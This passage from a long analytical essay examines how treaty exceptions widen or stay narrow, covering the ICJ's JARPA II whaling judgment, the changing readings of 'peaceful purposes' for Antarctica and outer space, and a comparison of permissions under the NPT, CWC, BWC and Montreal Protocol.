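| Rate of decline to detect | Over six years | Over twelve years |
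|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

The figures roughly follow a general rule for fitting a trend line:

whales needed per year ≈ k / (r² × T³)

Here r is the rate of change, T is the length of the study, and k depends on how much the whales vary and how certain the researchers want to be. Doubling the length of the study cuts the yearly number about eightfold, because the study collects more data over a longer time. Trying to detect a rate of change half as large raises the number about fourfold. Researchers can get almost any number from 18 to 1,617 with correct arithmetic, so a court that checked only the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

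The judges looked at the reasons for the choices. For five of the six such items in its plan, Japan gave no comparable explanation of the rate of change it wanted to detect, yet the choices consistently led to a total of about 850. Japan also had trouble explaining its six-year period for minkes. Its lawyers first said that the period matched the programme's six-yearly review, then withdrew that explanation and gave another. Japan's own scientific expert, Lars Walløe, described the period as "arbitrary". He thought 850 was about the right size but had the impression that money had influenced the sample sizes, which he did not find objectionable.

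Japan's plans for fin and humpback whales weakened its case further. It had justified doubling the minke catch by saying it wanted to model how the three species compete for food. But it used a twelve-year period for the two larger species, so the results would not be ready for the six-year review. In its own plan, Japan estimated that it needed at least 131 whales of each larger species a year to track one important item, the age of sexual maturity, but it proposed to take 50 of each. Walløe added that most fin whales lived north of the research area and that the ships could handle only the smaller ones.

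JARPA II also began before the Scientific Committee had finished reviewing JARPA. Japan said a pause would have interrupted data collection. The court replied that continuity was a reason to keep taking about 400 minke whales, but Japan took 853 in JARPA II's first season.

### Methods, catches and results

Japan had a stronger case that it had to kill some whales. Nobody can examine a living whale's stomach contents or internal organs, and Australia's experts accepted that research sometimes requires killing. The court expected Japan to show that it had considered whether biopsies, satellite tags and sighting surveys could reduce the number killed, though it did not require Japan to use lethal methods only as a last resort.

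A judge asked Japan for this analysis during the hearings. Japan produced a one-page summary of a disagreement in the Scientific Committee in 1997, and an unpublished paper from 2007 about the earlier programme. The paper damaged Japan's case because it described whale research as costly and called lethal methods, "which could recover the cost for research", more desirable.

Catches were also far below the targets. JARPA II killed an average of about 450 minkes a year, and only 103 in 2012–13. In its first seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan blamed a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by the campaign group Sea Shepherd. The court found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but noted that Japan had already fallen well short of its targets in the two seasons before the incidents Japan described.

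Japan then argued that smaller catches could still yield useful results if the research ran longer or accepted less precision. This was probably true, but it badly damaged Japan's case. If 450 whales were enough, Japan had not needed permits for 850. Otherwise, a serious research programme would have revised its aims or methods, and Japan had changed neither despite missing its targets for years.

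By the time of the hearings, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan cited only two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine whales and did not concern the programme's objectives. The court acknowledged that the main results might come later, but called the output so far limited. It also criticised the programme's lack of an end date and its lack of cooperation with other research institutions.

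The evidence on sample sizes seems the most important. A good research programme can publish slowly or lose a season to a fire, but Japan set its target of 850 minke whales a year before either problem arose, and it could not convincingly explain how it had chosen that number.

### The vote and the dissents

On 31 March 2014 the court ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more under that programme. The judges held that the moratorium covers any whaling that is neither scientific nor aboriginal. JARPA II broke the ban because it failed the research test, and the court did not decide whether the hunt was really commercial. The judges also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit its plans for review.

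Hisashi Owada, a Japanese judge and former president of the court, wrote the most developed dissent. He started from the words "thinks fit" and the rejected 1946 proposal, which suggest that the drafters trusted governments to design their own research. He also thought that judges were unqualified to assess a research design, and that Australia should have had to prove its case with conclusive evidence. Völkerrechtsblog notes that Owada admitted JARPA II was "far from a perfect programme" but objected to making Japan prove it was reasonable.

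Owada's best argument was that the majority claimed to apply a test of objective reasonableness but made its own assessment of the science. Japan had agreed to that test near the end of the hearings. It was borrowed from a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones in beef, in which the reviewing body asked only whether a government's decision had "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" behind it.

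Owada may be right that the majority went further than the standard Japan had accepted. But JARPA II would have struggled under his version too, because Japan could not give coherent reasons for its targets of 850 minke whales and 50 fin whales. The drafting history is also weaker support than it appears. The 1946 conference declined to require governments to consult the commission before issuing a permit, but that does not imply that nobody may review the permit afterwards. Only Japan knew how it had set its targets, and hardly any permit could have failed if the burden had been on Australia to prove bad faith conclusively.

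*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf* (2014) calls it "paradoxical" to describe a programme as scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research. Both can be true, however. A doctor who takes ten tubes of blood for a test that needs one is still carrying out a test, but nine of the tubes are not for the test. A stronger objection, which Yusuf did not make, is that on this reasoning only the surplus whales were unlawful, yet the court condemned every permit. The likely answer is that Japan had never established what smaller number the research would have justified.

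The other two dissenters were Mohamed Bennouna and Ronny Abraham. Bennouna accepted the test of objective reasonableness in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Bennouna*, so the court was less divided over its power to review permits than the vote suggests.

### From a smaller programme to withdrawal

Japan said it would comply, and it killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. It continued its North Pacific research hunt on a smaller scale, since the ruling did not cover that hunt or rule out future research whaling (Payne, *Australia v. Japan*, 2014).

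In November 2014 Japan proposed a new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A, that addressed many of the court's criticisms. It would kill 333 minke whales a year and no fin whales or humpbacks, last twelve years, and test non-lethal methods alongside the hunt. A panel of experts convened by the commission reviewed the plan early in 2015 and concluded that Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales. Japan did some further analysis and went ahead that December.

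On 6 October 2015, two months before the hunt resumed, Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. Its new declaration excludes disputes over research on the living resources of the sea, or over their conservation, management or exploitation. Japan had obeyed the 2014 judgment, but the new declaration prevented Australia from bringing the same kind of case to the court again.

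In September 2018 the commission rejected, by 41 votes to 27, a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. The following month, the committee that oversees the treaty on trade in endangered species found that Japan was breaking the treaty's rules by landing sei whales from the North Pacific research hunt for largely commercial use. In December Japan announced that it would leave the whaling convention. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and commercial whaling began the next day.

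Leaving the convention also meant giving up Antarctic whaling. Japan could no longer rely on Article VIII, and hunting on the high seas would have been hard to defend because the law of the sea requires states to work through international organisations to conserve whales. Japan confined its fleet to its territorial waters and exclusive economic zone, where it caught 307 whales in 2020, 303 in 2021 and 270 in 2022, mostly Bryde's whales. In 2024 it brought a new factory ship into service and added fin whales to the hunt, with a first quota of 59.

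Japan was still whaling in July 2026, when the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called the hunt illegal in *Japan's marine conservation claims undermined by continued whaling* (2026). The moratorium does not bind a country that has left the convention, so that charge would need some other legal basis. The moratorium remains in force. In 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and several other island states submitted a resolution to open the way for commercial whaling to resume, but it was dropped on the last day of the commission's meeting, according to Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

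### Did review discipline the exception or drive out its user?

The main evidence that the judgment restrained Japan is the whaling program it proposed afterward. Japan's earlier Antarctic permits had allowed up to 1,035 whales a year, while the new ones allowed 333, all of one species. Japan also set an end date and explained its sample size more fully. These changes follow the court's criticisms so closely that it is hard to attribute them to anything other than the judgment.

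The judgment did less for the whales. Japan killed an average of 199 whales a year in the Antarctic in the last four seasons of JARPA II and 334 a year in the four seasons of the new programme, when it hit its target almost exactly each time. Including the North Pacific, the yearly total was 471 in 2010–2013 and 488 in 2014–2018, even with the year's pause. The judgment removed a large allowance that Japan had mostly stopped using. Removing it still has some value, since catches in those earlier years might have been higher without the sabotage, but much less than the drop in the target from 850 to 333 implies.

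The claim that the judgment drove Japan out is plausible but hard to prove. Five years passed between the ruling and the exit, and Japan hunted in the Antarctic under Article VIII for four seasons in that time. The defeat of its proposal in 2018 and the trouble over sei whales were more immediate causes. Demand for whale meat had also fallen far below its level after the Second World War, which made expensive Antarctic voyages harder to justify. Still, the judgment had reduced research whaling and made it harder to defend, so Japan had less to lose by leaving. The 2015 declaration is better evidence of a direct reaction, and it suggests that Japan's first choice was to keep the exemption and remove the court's jurisdiction over it.

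After Japan left the commission, its average catch fell from 488 whales a year to 293, entirely because it stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Its North Pacific catch was almost unchanged, at 306 whales under permit in 2018 and 307 commercially in 2020. But other governments lost their say over the remaining hunt. Japan now sets its own quotas, and it did not need the commission's consent to add fin whales in 2024.

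Other governments that leave a treaty may not cut back as Japan did. Japan had whales in its own waters and a shrinking market, so it could leave the convention, hunt less and still keep an industry. Another government might leave a treaty in order to do more of what the treaty had restricted.

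## "Peaceful purposes" in Antarctica and outer space

No international court has decided what "peaceful purposes" means in Antarctica or in space, although one did rule on what counts as research whaling. Governments have settled the meaning through practice. The phrase still rules out nearly all military activity in Antarctica but very little in orbit. In September 2026 the United States announced that it has weapons in orbit.

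### Two treaties and one phrase

In 1950 a small war in Antarctica was plausible. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The US Navy had sent about 4,700 men there in 1946 to practise polar operations, and in 1952 Argentine troops fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. Then twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, cooperated on Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. In December 1959 the same twelve signed a treaty that set the territorial dispute aside and kept the continent for science. The treaty has 56 parties (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty, 2023).

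Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature", such as bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. It permits the use of military personnel and equipment for science or any other peaceful purpose. Much of the research would have been impossible otherwise, because navies and air forces had the icebreakers and cargo planes. Article VII opens every station to inspection "at all times".

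The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 borrowed much of the Antarctic Treaty's language but applied it to only part of space. Under Article IV, reprinted in FAA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, parties may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction into orbit. The article's second paragraph, quoted in NTI's *Outer Space Treaty*, reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". It bans military bases, fortifications, weapons tests and manoeuvres there, but omits the Antarctic Treaty's general ban on military measures.

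| | Antarctica | Moon and other celestial bodies | Earth orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful purposes only? | Yes | Yes | No binding rule |
| What the treaty bans | Any military measure | Bases, fortifications, weapons tests, manoeuvres, weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Inspection | All stations, at any time | Stations, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis | None |

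According to *Peaceful Purposes*, a statement from the International Institute of Space Law, the phrase "peaceful purposes" appears in the Outer Space Treaty's preamble as a general principle but only once in its binding text, in the sentence about the Moon. A government that puts a conventional weapon into orbit therefore breaks no express ban, however "peaceful" is defined. The definition still matters on the Moon, in political argument, and in the national and European rules that adopted the same words.

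### Non-military or non-aggressive

Neither treaty defines "peaceful", and the NPT doesn't either. The word can be read narrowly to mean non-military, which excludes spy satellites, or broadly to mean non-aggressive, which includes them as long as their owners aren't using them to attack anyone.

The best argument for the narrow reading is that the broad one makes the word "peaceful" redundant, because the UN Charter already forbids aggression and Article III of the Outer Space Treaty already applies the Charter to space. Persoz (2023) writes that equating "peaceful" with the Charter's rule on force empties the principle of its content. The permission for military personnel to do research on the Moon also supports the narrow reading, since it would be unnecessary if ordinary military activity counted as peaceful.

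Supporters of the broad reading reply that international law treats self-defence as compatible with peace, and that most governments with space programmes have acted on this view. Their case is stronger for orbit than for the Moon. The drafters knew that both superpowers were flying military satellites, and they chose to ban only weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

### How spy satellites settled the question

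The United States initially wanted to keep space exclusively peaceful, and in January 1957 its UN ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, proposed international monitoring to ensure this. The Soviet Union rejected the Western proposals that year, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. The Soviets were about to test their first intercontinental missile and launch Sputnik.

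According to War on the Rocks, Lodge's proposal was completely sincere, but the Eisenhower administration soon saw its disadvantages. The United States was developing satellites to photograph the Soviet Union, where it had few other ways of counting missiles. In August 1960 one of them returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all earlier U-2 spy plane flights combined. By December 1962 the United States was arguing at the United Nations that "peaceful" meant non-aggressive.

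Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space*, a 1960s analysis, sets out the legal dispute. The United States claimed a right to know about preparations for war inside a closed society, and argued that satellites providing this knowledge were defensive. The Soviet Union replied that it would never start a war, so a system for watching it could only serve an attack. It also considered any such photography espionage. The first Soviet argument is circular. The espionage argument lost much of its appeal once the Soviet Union had its own photographic satellites in 1962, and the Soviets dropped their demand for a ban in 1963.

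The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty as a package in which the United States gained a legal right to fly reconnaissance satellites over other countries. In exchange, it accepted liability for damage its space objects caused and a duty not to interfere with others' activities in space.

This scope drift did some good. In their 1972 agreements on nuclear arms, the two governments promised not to interfere with the satellites each relied on to check the other's compliance. A strict ban on military satellites would have made those agreements much harder to verify. But if a definition admits cameras because they are defensive, there is no obvious reason to exclude a defensive weapon.

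### Japan from 1969 to 2008

Japan kept the narrow reading for almost four decades. In 1969, the year Japan founded its space development agency, the lower house of its parliament unanimously resolved that the country would use space only for peaceful purposes. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Basic Space Law stirs concern over expanded military use* recounts that the government took this to mean non-military purposes. The resolution was not a law, but it was stricter than the Outer Space Treaty required.

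The government made its first concession in February 1985, when it told a parliamentary committee that the armed forces could not have satellites for destructive purposes but could use general ones such as Inmarsat and Intelsat, which carried civilian telephone calls (Pacific Forum (2020)). The Defence Agency still could not develop its own satellites. This was a sensible compromise, since banning soldiers from a telephone network open to everyone else would have achieved little. But it tied the limit to the civilian market, so the armed forces could use better satellites whenever civilians did, without a further decision by parliament.

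In 1998 North Korea fired a rocket over Japan, and in 2003 Japan launched its first intelligence satellites. To comply with the 1985 rule, the government limited their performance to roughly that of commercial satellites. A 2006 policy paper, quoted in Tansa's *Buying Policy*, called the 1969 resolution an obstacle and said the limit might have kept the satellites from reaching their potential.

The Space Review attributes the final change to North Korea's missile launches into the Sea of Japan in 2006 and China's destruction of a satellite in a weapons test in 2007. Japan's ruling parties introduced a bill in June 2007. According to Aoki (2010), its main purposes included relaxing the meaning of peaceful use from "non-military" to "non-aggressive" and helping the space industry. Parliament passed it on 21 May 2008, after four hours of debate according to Tansa. The Basic Space Law took effect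 on 27 August (ISDP's *The Evolution of Japan's Space Strategy*).

Supporters said the bill allowed only defensive uses and brought Japan into line with international standards (NTI's *Japan's Space Law Revision*). They were right about the standards, because by 2008 hardly any other country with a space programme held the narrow view. Atomic bomb survivors were among those alarmed by the change. Japan launched its first dedicated military communications satellite in 2017.

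### The European Space Agency in 2025

The European Space Agency's (ESA) 1975 founding convention commits it, in Article II, to promote cooperation in space research and technology "for exclusively peaceful purposes" (United Nations, 1983). For its first 50 years, ESA presented itself as a purely civil agency and disavowed any connection to defence, according to Breaking Defense's *ESA leaders greenlight $1.6 billion for new 'non-aggressive' space security initiative* (2025).

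That changed within a few months. In June 2025 ESA's council (2025) cleared the way for the European Resilience from Space programme. In an October speech in Brussels, ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, described its purpose as supplying intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance, navigation and secure communications. Ministers approved it in November, at a meeting that gave ESA a record €22.3 billion. Breaking Defense puts the programme's share at €1.35 billion, or about 6%, while Payload's *Q&A With Laurent Jaffart, ESA's Director of Resilience, Navigation and Connectivity* reports more than €1.2 billion for defensive projects. Governments were worried about Russian threats to their satellites and about depending on the United States.

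ESA's members passed a resolution stating that the agency's framework already provides "the credentials and tools" for developing space systems for security and defence, as slides from ESA's press conference show. The members did not amend Article II.

When asked about the apparent contradiction, ESA replied that it and its members had "consistently" read the phrase as prohibiting only aggressive activities. Parsonson quotes this reply in *Europe in Space*, along with Sarah Madden, a space lawyer, who agrees that the broad reading is legally sound but says that ESA stayed out of security and defence in its early years and adopted this reading over at least the last two decades. Earlier programmes support her account. Well before 2025, ESA helped to develop the Galileo navigation system, which has an encrypted service for governments. But ESA's announcement, *ESA Member States commit to largest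 contributions at Ministerial* (2025), called the new defence mandate "an historic change", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that it had always read the phrase the same way.

ESA is still far from building weapons. The programme's initial funding goes to sharing satellite images and developing navigation services. Parsonson is more concerned about priorities. Governments pledged €167 million for the programme's Earth observation element, more than the €100 million requested, but only about €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA wanted for exploration. He also fears that adversaries will treat ESA's civilian facilities as military targets.

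Japan and ESA both openly changed how they read "peaceful purposes." Japan needed a statute to do so, but ESA needed only a vote on its budget, because the members who fund the agency also decide what its convention means.

### Weapons in orbit

In 1975 the Soviet Union test-fired a conventional weapon in orbit, a cannon on the military space station Salyut 3. On 14 September 2026 the US Air Force Secretary, Troy Meink, said that the Space Force has "on-orbit space control weapons" able to defend American forces. Albon (2026), in *Meink Reveals Space Force Has On-Orbit Space Control Weapons*, calls this the Pentagon's most direct acknowledgement that it operates offensive capabilities in space. Meink did not say what kind of weapons they are (Stassis (2026), *US Air Force secretary reveals deployment of on-orbit space control weapons*). The next day the head of the Space Force, General Douglas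 Schiess, gave Russian and Chinese advances as the reason for the disclosure (Novelly (2026), *'It was time' to admit US has weapons in orbit*).

A larger deployment may follow with Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would include interceptors that wait in orbit and strike enemy missiles soon after launch. The Space Force has chosen companies to build prototypes and plans flight demonstrations in 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*).

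The system could need thousands of interceptors, as Scoles (2026) reports in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, because most of them are in the wrong place at any moment. If each could reach a missile within 1,000 kilometres, it would cover about 3 million of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. With the interceptors spread evenly, only about one in 160 would be close enough to respond to a given launch.

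The legal case for space-based interceptors is simple. They destroy by collision, so they are not weapons of mass destruction and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty does not cover them. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did ban them, but the United States left it in 2002. Critics can appeal to the Outer Space Treaty's preamble and its duty to avoid harmful interference, but neither bans them. The stronger objection is strategic. SIPRI warns that other states would see the interceptors as a threat and a possible anti-satellite weapon, and would have reason to build their own. The fear is reasonable, because hitting a satellite on a predictable path should be easier than hitting an accelerating missile.

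Russia and China have proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space. The United States and its allies opposed the draft because nobody could verify it and because, they said, no country was putting weapons in space (Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral*). The second reason no longer holds after Meink's announcement. The first still applies, since it is hard to tell from the ground what a satellite is for. In June 2025 a Russian spacecraft released a smaller one near an American government satellite, and analysts renewed their claims that Russia's "inspector satellites" are dormant weapons (Meduza's *Space is already militarized* (2025)).

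Russia may also be preparing to break the existing ban. In 2024, the United States alleged that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denies. Putting one in orbit would clearly violate Article IV, but the treaty has no means of enforcement, as the Lieber Institute's *Countering Space-Based Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2025) points out. Article IV also doesn't provide for verification, according to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026).

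A harder case is a reported Russian weapon against Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, which could fill parts of low orbit with debris. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Nuclear* examines it under Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, because the damage could be widespread, indiscriminate and long-lasting. The treaty doesn't define weapons of mass destruction. A 1948 UN definition includes future weapons as destructive as nuclear, chemical or biological ones, but its drafters had deaths in mind, and a debris weapon might kill nobody.

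### Inspection in Antarctica

The Antarctic Treaty allows unusually intrusive inspections. Any of the 29 states with voting rights under the treaty can appoint observers, who may visit or fly over any part of Antarctica at any time. A state does not need to allege a violation or get approval from an international body first. States must also give notice of their expeditions, stations and any military personnel or equipment they are sending.

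New Zealand, Australia, Britain and the United States carried out the first inspections in the 1963–64 season. American teams visited Soviet stations repeatedly during the Cold War, when no American could have inspected a laboratory inside the Soviet Union. In 2012 American and Russian teams jointly inspected stations run by other countries. In 2020 an American team visited the site on Inexpressible Island, in the Ross Sea, where China was building its fifth station.

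No inspectors have reported a military base or a weapons test. This is decent evidence against large violations, since an airbase would need ships, fuel and buildings that satellites could see. It is weaker evidence against small ones, because reaching a station is expensive, teams rarely stay more than a day, and inspectors have visited the crowded Antarctic Peninsula far more often than remote parts of the interior. Since the 1990s, they have also devoted much of their attention to waste and fuel storage.

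Notices about military personnel have also been incomplete. Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand political scientist, has accused China of failing to declare some of its military activity. Article I expressly allows a naval officer to drive a tractor, but failing to report the officer breaches the duty to give notice and makes the permission harder to police.

### Satellite ground stations with military uses

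Antarctica is an excellent place to communicate with satellites. A satellite in polar orbit at 800 kilometres circles the Earth about 14 times a day and passes near the South Pole each time. An antenna close to the pole can reach it on most of those orbits, while one in Europe can reach it on only a few.

Norway opened a commercial ground station, TrollSat, at its Troll base in 2007. In a 2011 book, the Norwegian journalist Bård Wormdal argued that some of the data it handled served armed forces. Norway maintains that the station complies with the treaty. China's newest station, Qinling, opened on Inexpressible Island in February 2024. In 2023, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, warned that a ground station there could collect signals from Australia and New Zealand. China says that Qinling is for science and follows the rules.

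Western governments are in a poor position to complain about Antarctic facilities with military uses. The American station at McMurdo has received data from US military weather satellites. Several countries also keep reference receivers in Antarctica that make satellite navigation more accurate for both ships and missiles.

Whether any of this violates Article I depends on where the military measure takes place. If an officer in Europe uses an image to choose a target, the military act arguably happens in Europe, and the antenna in Antarctica has only passed on data. This reading suits every country with an antenna there. On the other view, an antenna that regularly serves an army is military support equipment, like a fuel depot, and the treaty bans "any measures", with no exception for passive ones. The second view seems closer to the text when a station exists mainly for military customers,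 but it is much less convincing for a weather antenna whose data an air force also reads.

No treaty meeting has settled the question, and inspectors can't settle it either. They can photograph the satellite dish and ask who its customers are, but encrypted data looks the same whether it comes from a climate satellite or a spy satellite.

### Scientific research on minerals

In 1988 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under licence. Australia and France refused to ratify it, and in 1991 the parties signed an environmental protocol at Madrid instead. Article 7 of the protocol, a single sentence, prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources "other than scientific research".

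This ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. From that year, 50 years after the protocol took effect, any state with voting rights can call a conference to review the protocol. Lifting the ban would require a binding system for regulating mining and the consent of all 26 states that had voting rights in 1991.

The protocol doesn't define scientific research, and geologists use much the same methods to study a continent's history as to look for oil. In a seismic survey, a ship fires compressed air into the water and records the echoes from layers of rock below. The depth of a layer is roughly

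depth = speed of sound × echo time ÷ 2

Seismic echoes from rock layers five kilometres down can show when Antarctica broke away from Africa and where oil could have collected. The 1988 convention on Antarctic minerals defined prospecting partly by its aim of identifying areas with mineral potential, so a ship could carry out both scientific research and prospecting on the same voyage, along the same course.

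Russia has tested this exemption. In February 2020 Rosgeologia, the state geological company, announced that the ship *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky* had carried out seismic surveys in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off the part of Antarctica that Norway claims. The company said the purpose was to assess the area's oil and gas prospects. It has estimated the potential hydrocarbons around Antarctica at about 70 billion tonnes. In 2024 British newspapers converted this to 511 billion barrels and reported it as a discovery. However, nobody has drilled a well there, and the figure is a guess based on the thickness and type of the rock.

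Russia insists that the work is scientific and that it respects the mining ban, which it and the other parties reaffirmed in 2016. David Rutley, a British minister, told a parliamentary committee in May 2024 that Russia had repeatedly given assurances of this. Klaus Dodds, a British specialist in polar politics, told the same committee that the surveys could be prospecting.

Russia's best argument is the wording of Article 7, which bans activities "relating to mineral resources" but exempts scientific research. The exemption therefore seems to permit research about minerals themselves, such as a study of how much oil a basin might hold. The best evidence for the critics is that Rosgeologia itself gave the purpose as assessing oil prospects, which is a description of prospecting.

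Publication and the spacing of survey lines could help to distinguish science from prospecting. Antarctic scientists have run a shared library for seismic data since 1991. Under its rules, researchers should deposit their data within four years and release it to everyone within eight. A company that hoped to drill would want to keep the data to itself. Russian geophysicists have contributed to the library and published widely, which counts in their favour. A ship that sails 4,000 kilometres along lines 20 kilometres apart can roughly map a basin of 80,000 square kilometres, and Russia's surveys appear to be of this kind. An oil company preparing to drill wants lines perhaps 100 metres apart, so the same voyage would cover only 400 square kilometres.

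Public evidence suggests that Russia is doing regional geology partly to learn what the minerals are worth. Nobody has shown that this breaks Article 7 of the Madrid Protocol. The protocol lets a party take a dispute over the article to binding settlement. Judges or arbitrators could then ask whether the design of the work fits its stated scientific aims, as the International Court of Justice did in the case on Japan's whaling. No government has tried this. Several fund seismic surveys of their own, and a ruling that defined research narrowly would affect those too.

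### Why the phrase held better on the ice

The low military value of Antarctica probably explains most of the difference. Nobody lives there permanently, supplies arrive by ship for only a few months a year, and long-range missiles left little reason to base weapons so far from any target. Satellites, by contrast, guide weapons and find targets every day. The best evidence comes from Antarctica's satellite ground stations. They are subject to the same explicit ban and inspections as everything else on the continent, but they are the one facility there that armed forces have a strong reason to want, and the non-military rule has weakened for them. Japan and ESA also moved away from the narrow reading after governments came to feel threatened.

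The wording also made some difference. A government that wanted an Antarctic airbase could not defend it as non-aggressive, because the treaty bans all military measures and specifically mentions bases. In orbit, the one explicit ban, which covers nuclear weapons, has lasted better than the vaguer principle of peaceful use. No country is known to have stationed a nuclear weapon there since 1967, although orbit has great military value and nobody inspects it. This may be partly because nuclear missiles on land and in submarines are cheaper and easier to control.

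Inspections have found no serious violation, so their effect is hard to measure. Their main benefit may have been reassurance. During the Cold War the Americans could verify that a Soviet station contained no missiles, which removed one reason to send their own. In orbit each government has to guess what the others have, and Schiess cited the Russian and Chinese programmes when explaining the American one.

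The Moon may eventually help show which of these explanations is right. The Outer Space Treaty explicitly bans military bases and weapons tests there, much as the Antarctic Treaty does in Antarctica, but it gives a weaker right of inspection. Until now, no country has had much military use for the Moon. The United States and China both plan to land people there within a few years, near the same scarce ice deposits at the south pole.

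## Why some exceptions stayed narrow and others did not

Antarctica and Earth orbit differ in military value as well as in the wording of their treaties, so comparing the two can't show how much the wording mattered. Adding more cases helps, so the table covers thirteen permissions from seven treaties. Its column on cover can list only cases that somebody discovered.

| Permission | Who decides | Numerical limit | Expiry | Inspection | Drift | Cover | Breakout |
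|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment and reprocessing (NPT) | Each state | None | None | IAEA | Yes, 60% in Iran | Iraq, North Korea, Iran | North Korea |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions (NPT) | The nuclear powers | No devices for anyone else | None, but now closed | International observers | No | No | No |
| Schedule 1 chemicals (CWC) | Each state, within treaty limits | One tonne per state | None | OPCW | No | None known | No |
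| Law enforcement (CWC) | Each state | None | None | None | Yes, partly reversed in 2021 | Probably, tear gas in Ukraine | No |
| Peaceful and protective work (BWC) | Each state | None | None | None | Disputed, US biodefence | Soviet Union | Soviet reserve plants |
| Essential uses (Montreal) | All parties | Tonnes per country | Yearly | Expert review of requests | No | None known | No |
| Critical uses (Montreal) | All parties | Tonnes per country | Yearly | Expert review of requests | No, after a large start | None known | No |
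| Quarantine and pre-shipment (Montreal) | Each state | None | None | None | Yes | Suspected | No |
| Feedstock (Montreal) | Each state | None | None | None | Yes | Suspected | No |
| Laboratories (Montreal) | All parties, by general rule | Container size only | None since 2019 | None | No | None known | No |
| Scientific whaling | Each state, then a court | Chosen by the state | None | Committee may comment | Yes | Disputed | Japan left in 2019 |
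| Peaceful use of Antarctica | Each state | None | None | Any voting state, any time | Slight, satellite stations | None found | No |
| Peaceful use of Earth orbit | Each state | None | None | None | Yes | Suspected | No |

### Patterns and their exceptions

For four of the permissions in the table, someone other than the user fixed the amount: peaceful nuclear explosions, Schedule 1 chemicals, essential uses and critical uses. All four stayed narrow or closed. Of the other nine, seven widened or helped someone do what the treaty forbids. The remaining two cover laboratory chemicals and Antarctica. Chemists buy ozone-depleting solvents in small bottles and have little use for more, and few armed forces want a base in Antarctica.

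A limit does little to keep an exception narrow if the country using the exception sets the limit. Japan's whaling permits always specified a maximum catch, but Japan itself chose the figure of 850 minke whales.

Only two of these exceptions needed renewal every year, the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for essential and critical uses, and both ended. This suggests that expiry dates help, but the sample is small, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's permission for Schedule 1 chemicals has not grown since 1997 despite having no expiry date. The effect also depends on whether the permission or its limits expire. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, the cap on enrichment was due to lapse after 15 years, which would have left Iran permitted to enrich without that cap.

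Closer inspection did not reliably keep exceptions narrow. Inspectors examine enrichment more closely than anything else in the table, yet it has one of the worst records. The exception for inhaler propellant shrank to nothing, although no treaty inspectors visited the propellant's users. Inspectors can report that a stockpile is growing, but they can't shrink it if the treaty sets no ceiling. They do affect how soon other governments find out about cheating. The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration within months, while Biopreparat operated for about sixteen years before its first senior defector reached Britain.

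### Comparisons inside a single treaty

Two permissions in the same treaty have the same member governments and cover the same years, so comparing them rules out many rival explanations. The Montreal Protocol allows an unusually close comparison because it set different terms for two uses of the same chemical, carbon tetrachloride. China had to ask the other parties for a specific tonnage when its laboratories needed the chemical to test water for oil, while factories using it as a feedstock to make refrigerants needed no permission. Feedstock use grew by 4% to 5% a year between 2014 and 2024, according to Reimann and colleagues.

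The study traces the missing cap partly to an expectation in the early 1990s that feedstock use would decline, since carbon tetrachloride was then mainly used to make the CFCs that the treaty was abolishing. Instead, manufacturers found new uses for the exempted chemicals, including in newer refrigerants and a plastic for car batteries, so the exemption widened without anyone having to reinterpret it. Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, told MIT that production of ozone-depleting substances has "pretty much ceased" except for feedstock.

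The growth in tonnage does exaggerate the harm. TEAP's *2026 Progress Report* weights each chemical by how much ozone it can destroy. On that measure, feedstock production fell from about 712,000 tonnes in 1993, when CFC production was ending, to 329,000 in 1998. It then roughly doubled to 685,000 in 2022, still below the 1993 level.

The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar contrast. It caps Schedule 1 chemicals and subjects them to inspection, but lets police hold tear gas in any amount. There is no public evidence that a declared Schedule 1 laboratory has supplied a weapon, whereas tear gas has reached the battlefield in Ukraine. A cap is not the only remedy, since the parties narrowed the law-enforcement permission in 2021 without setting a numerical limit, but that change took 19 years.

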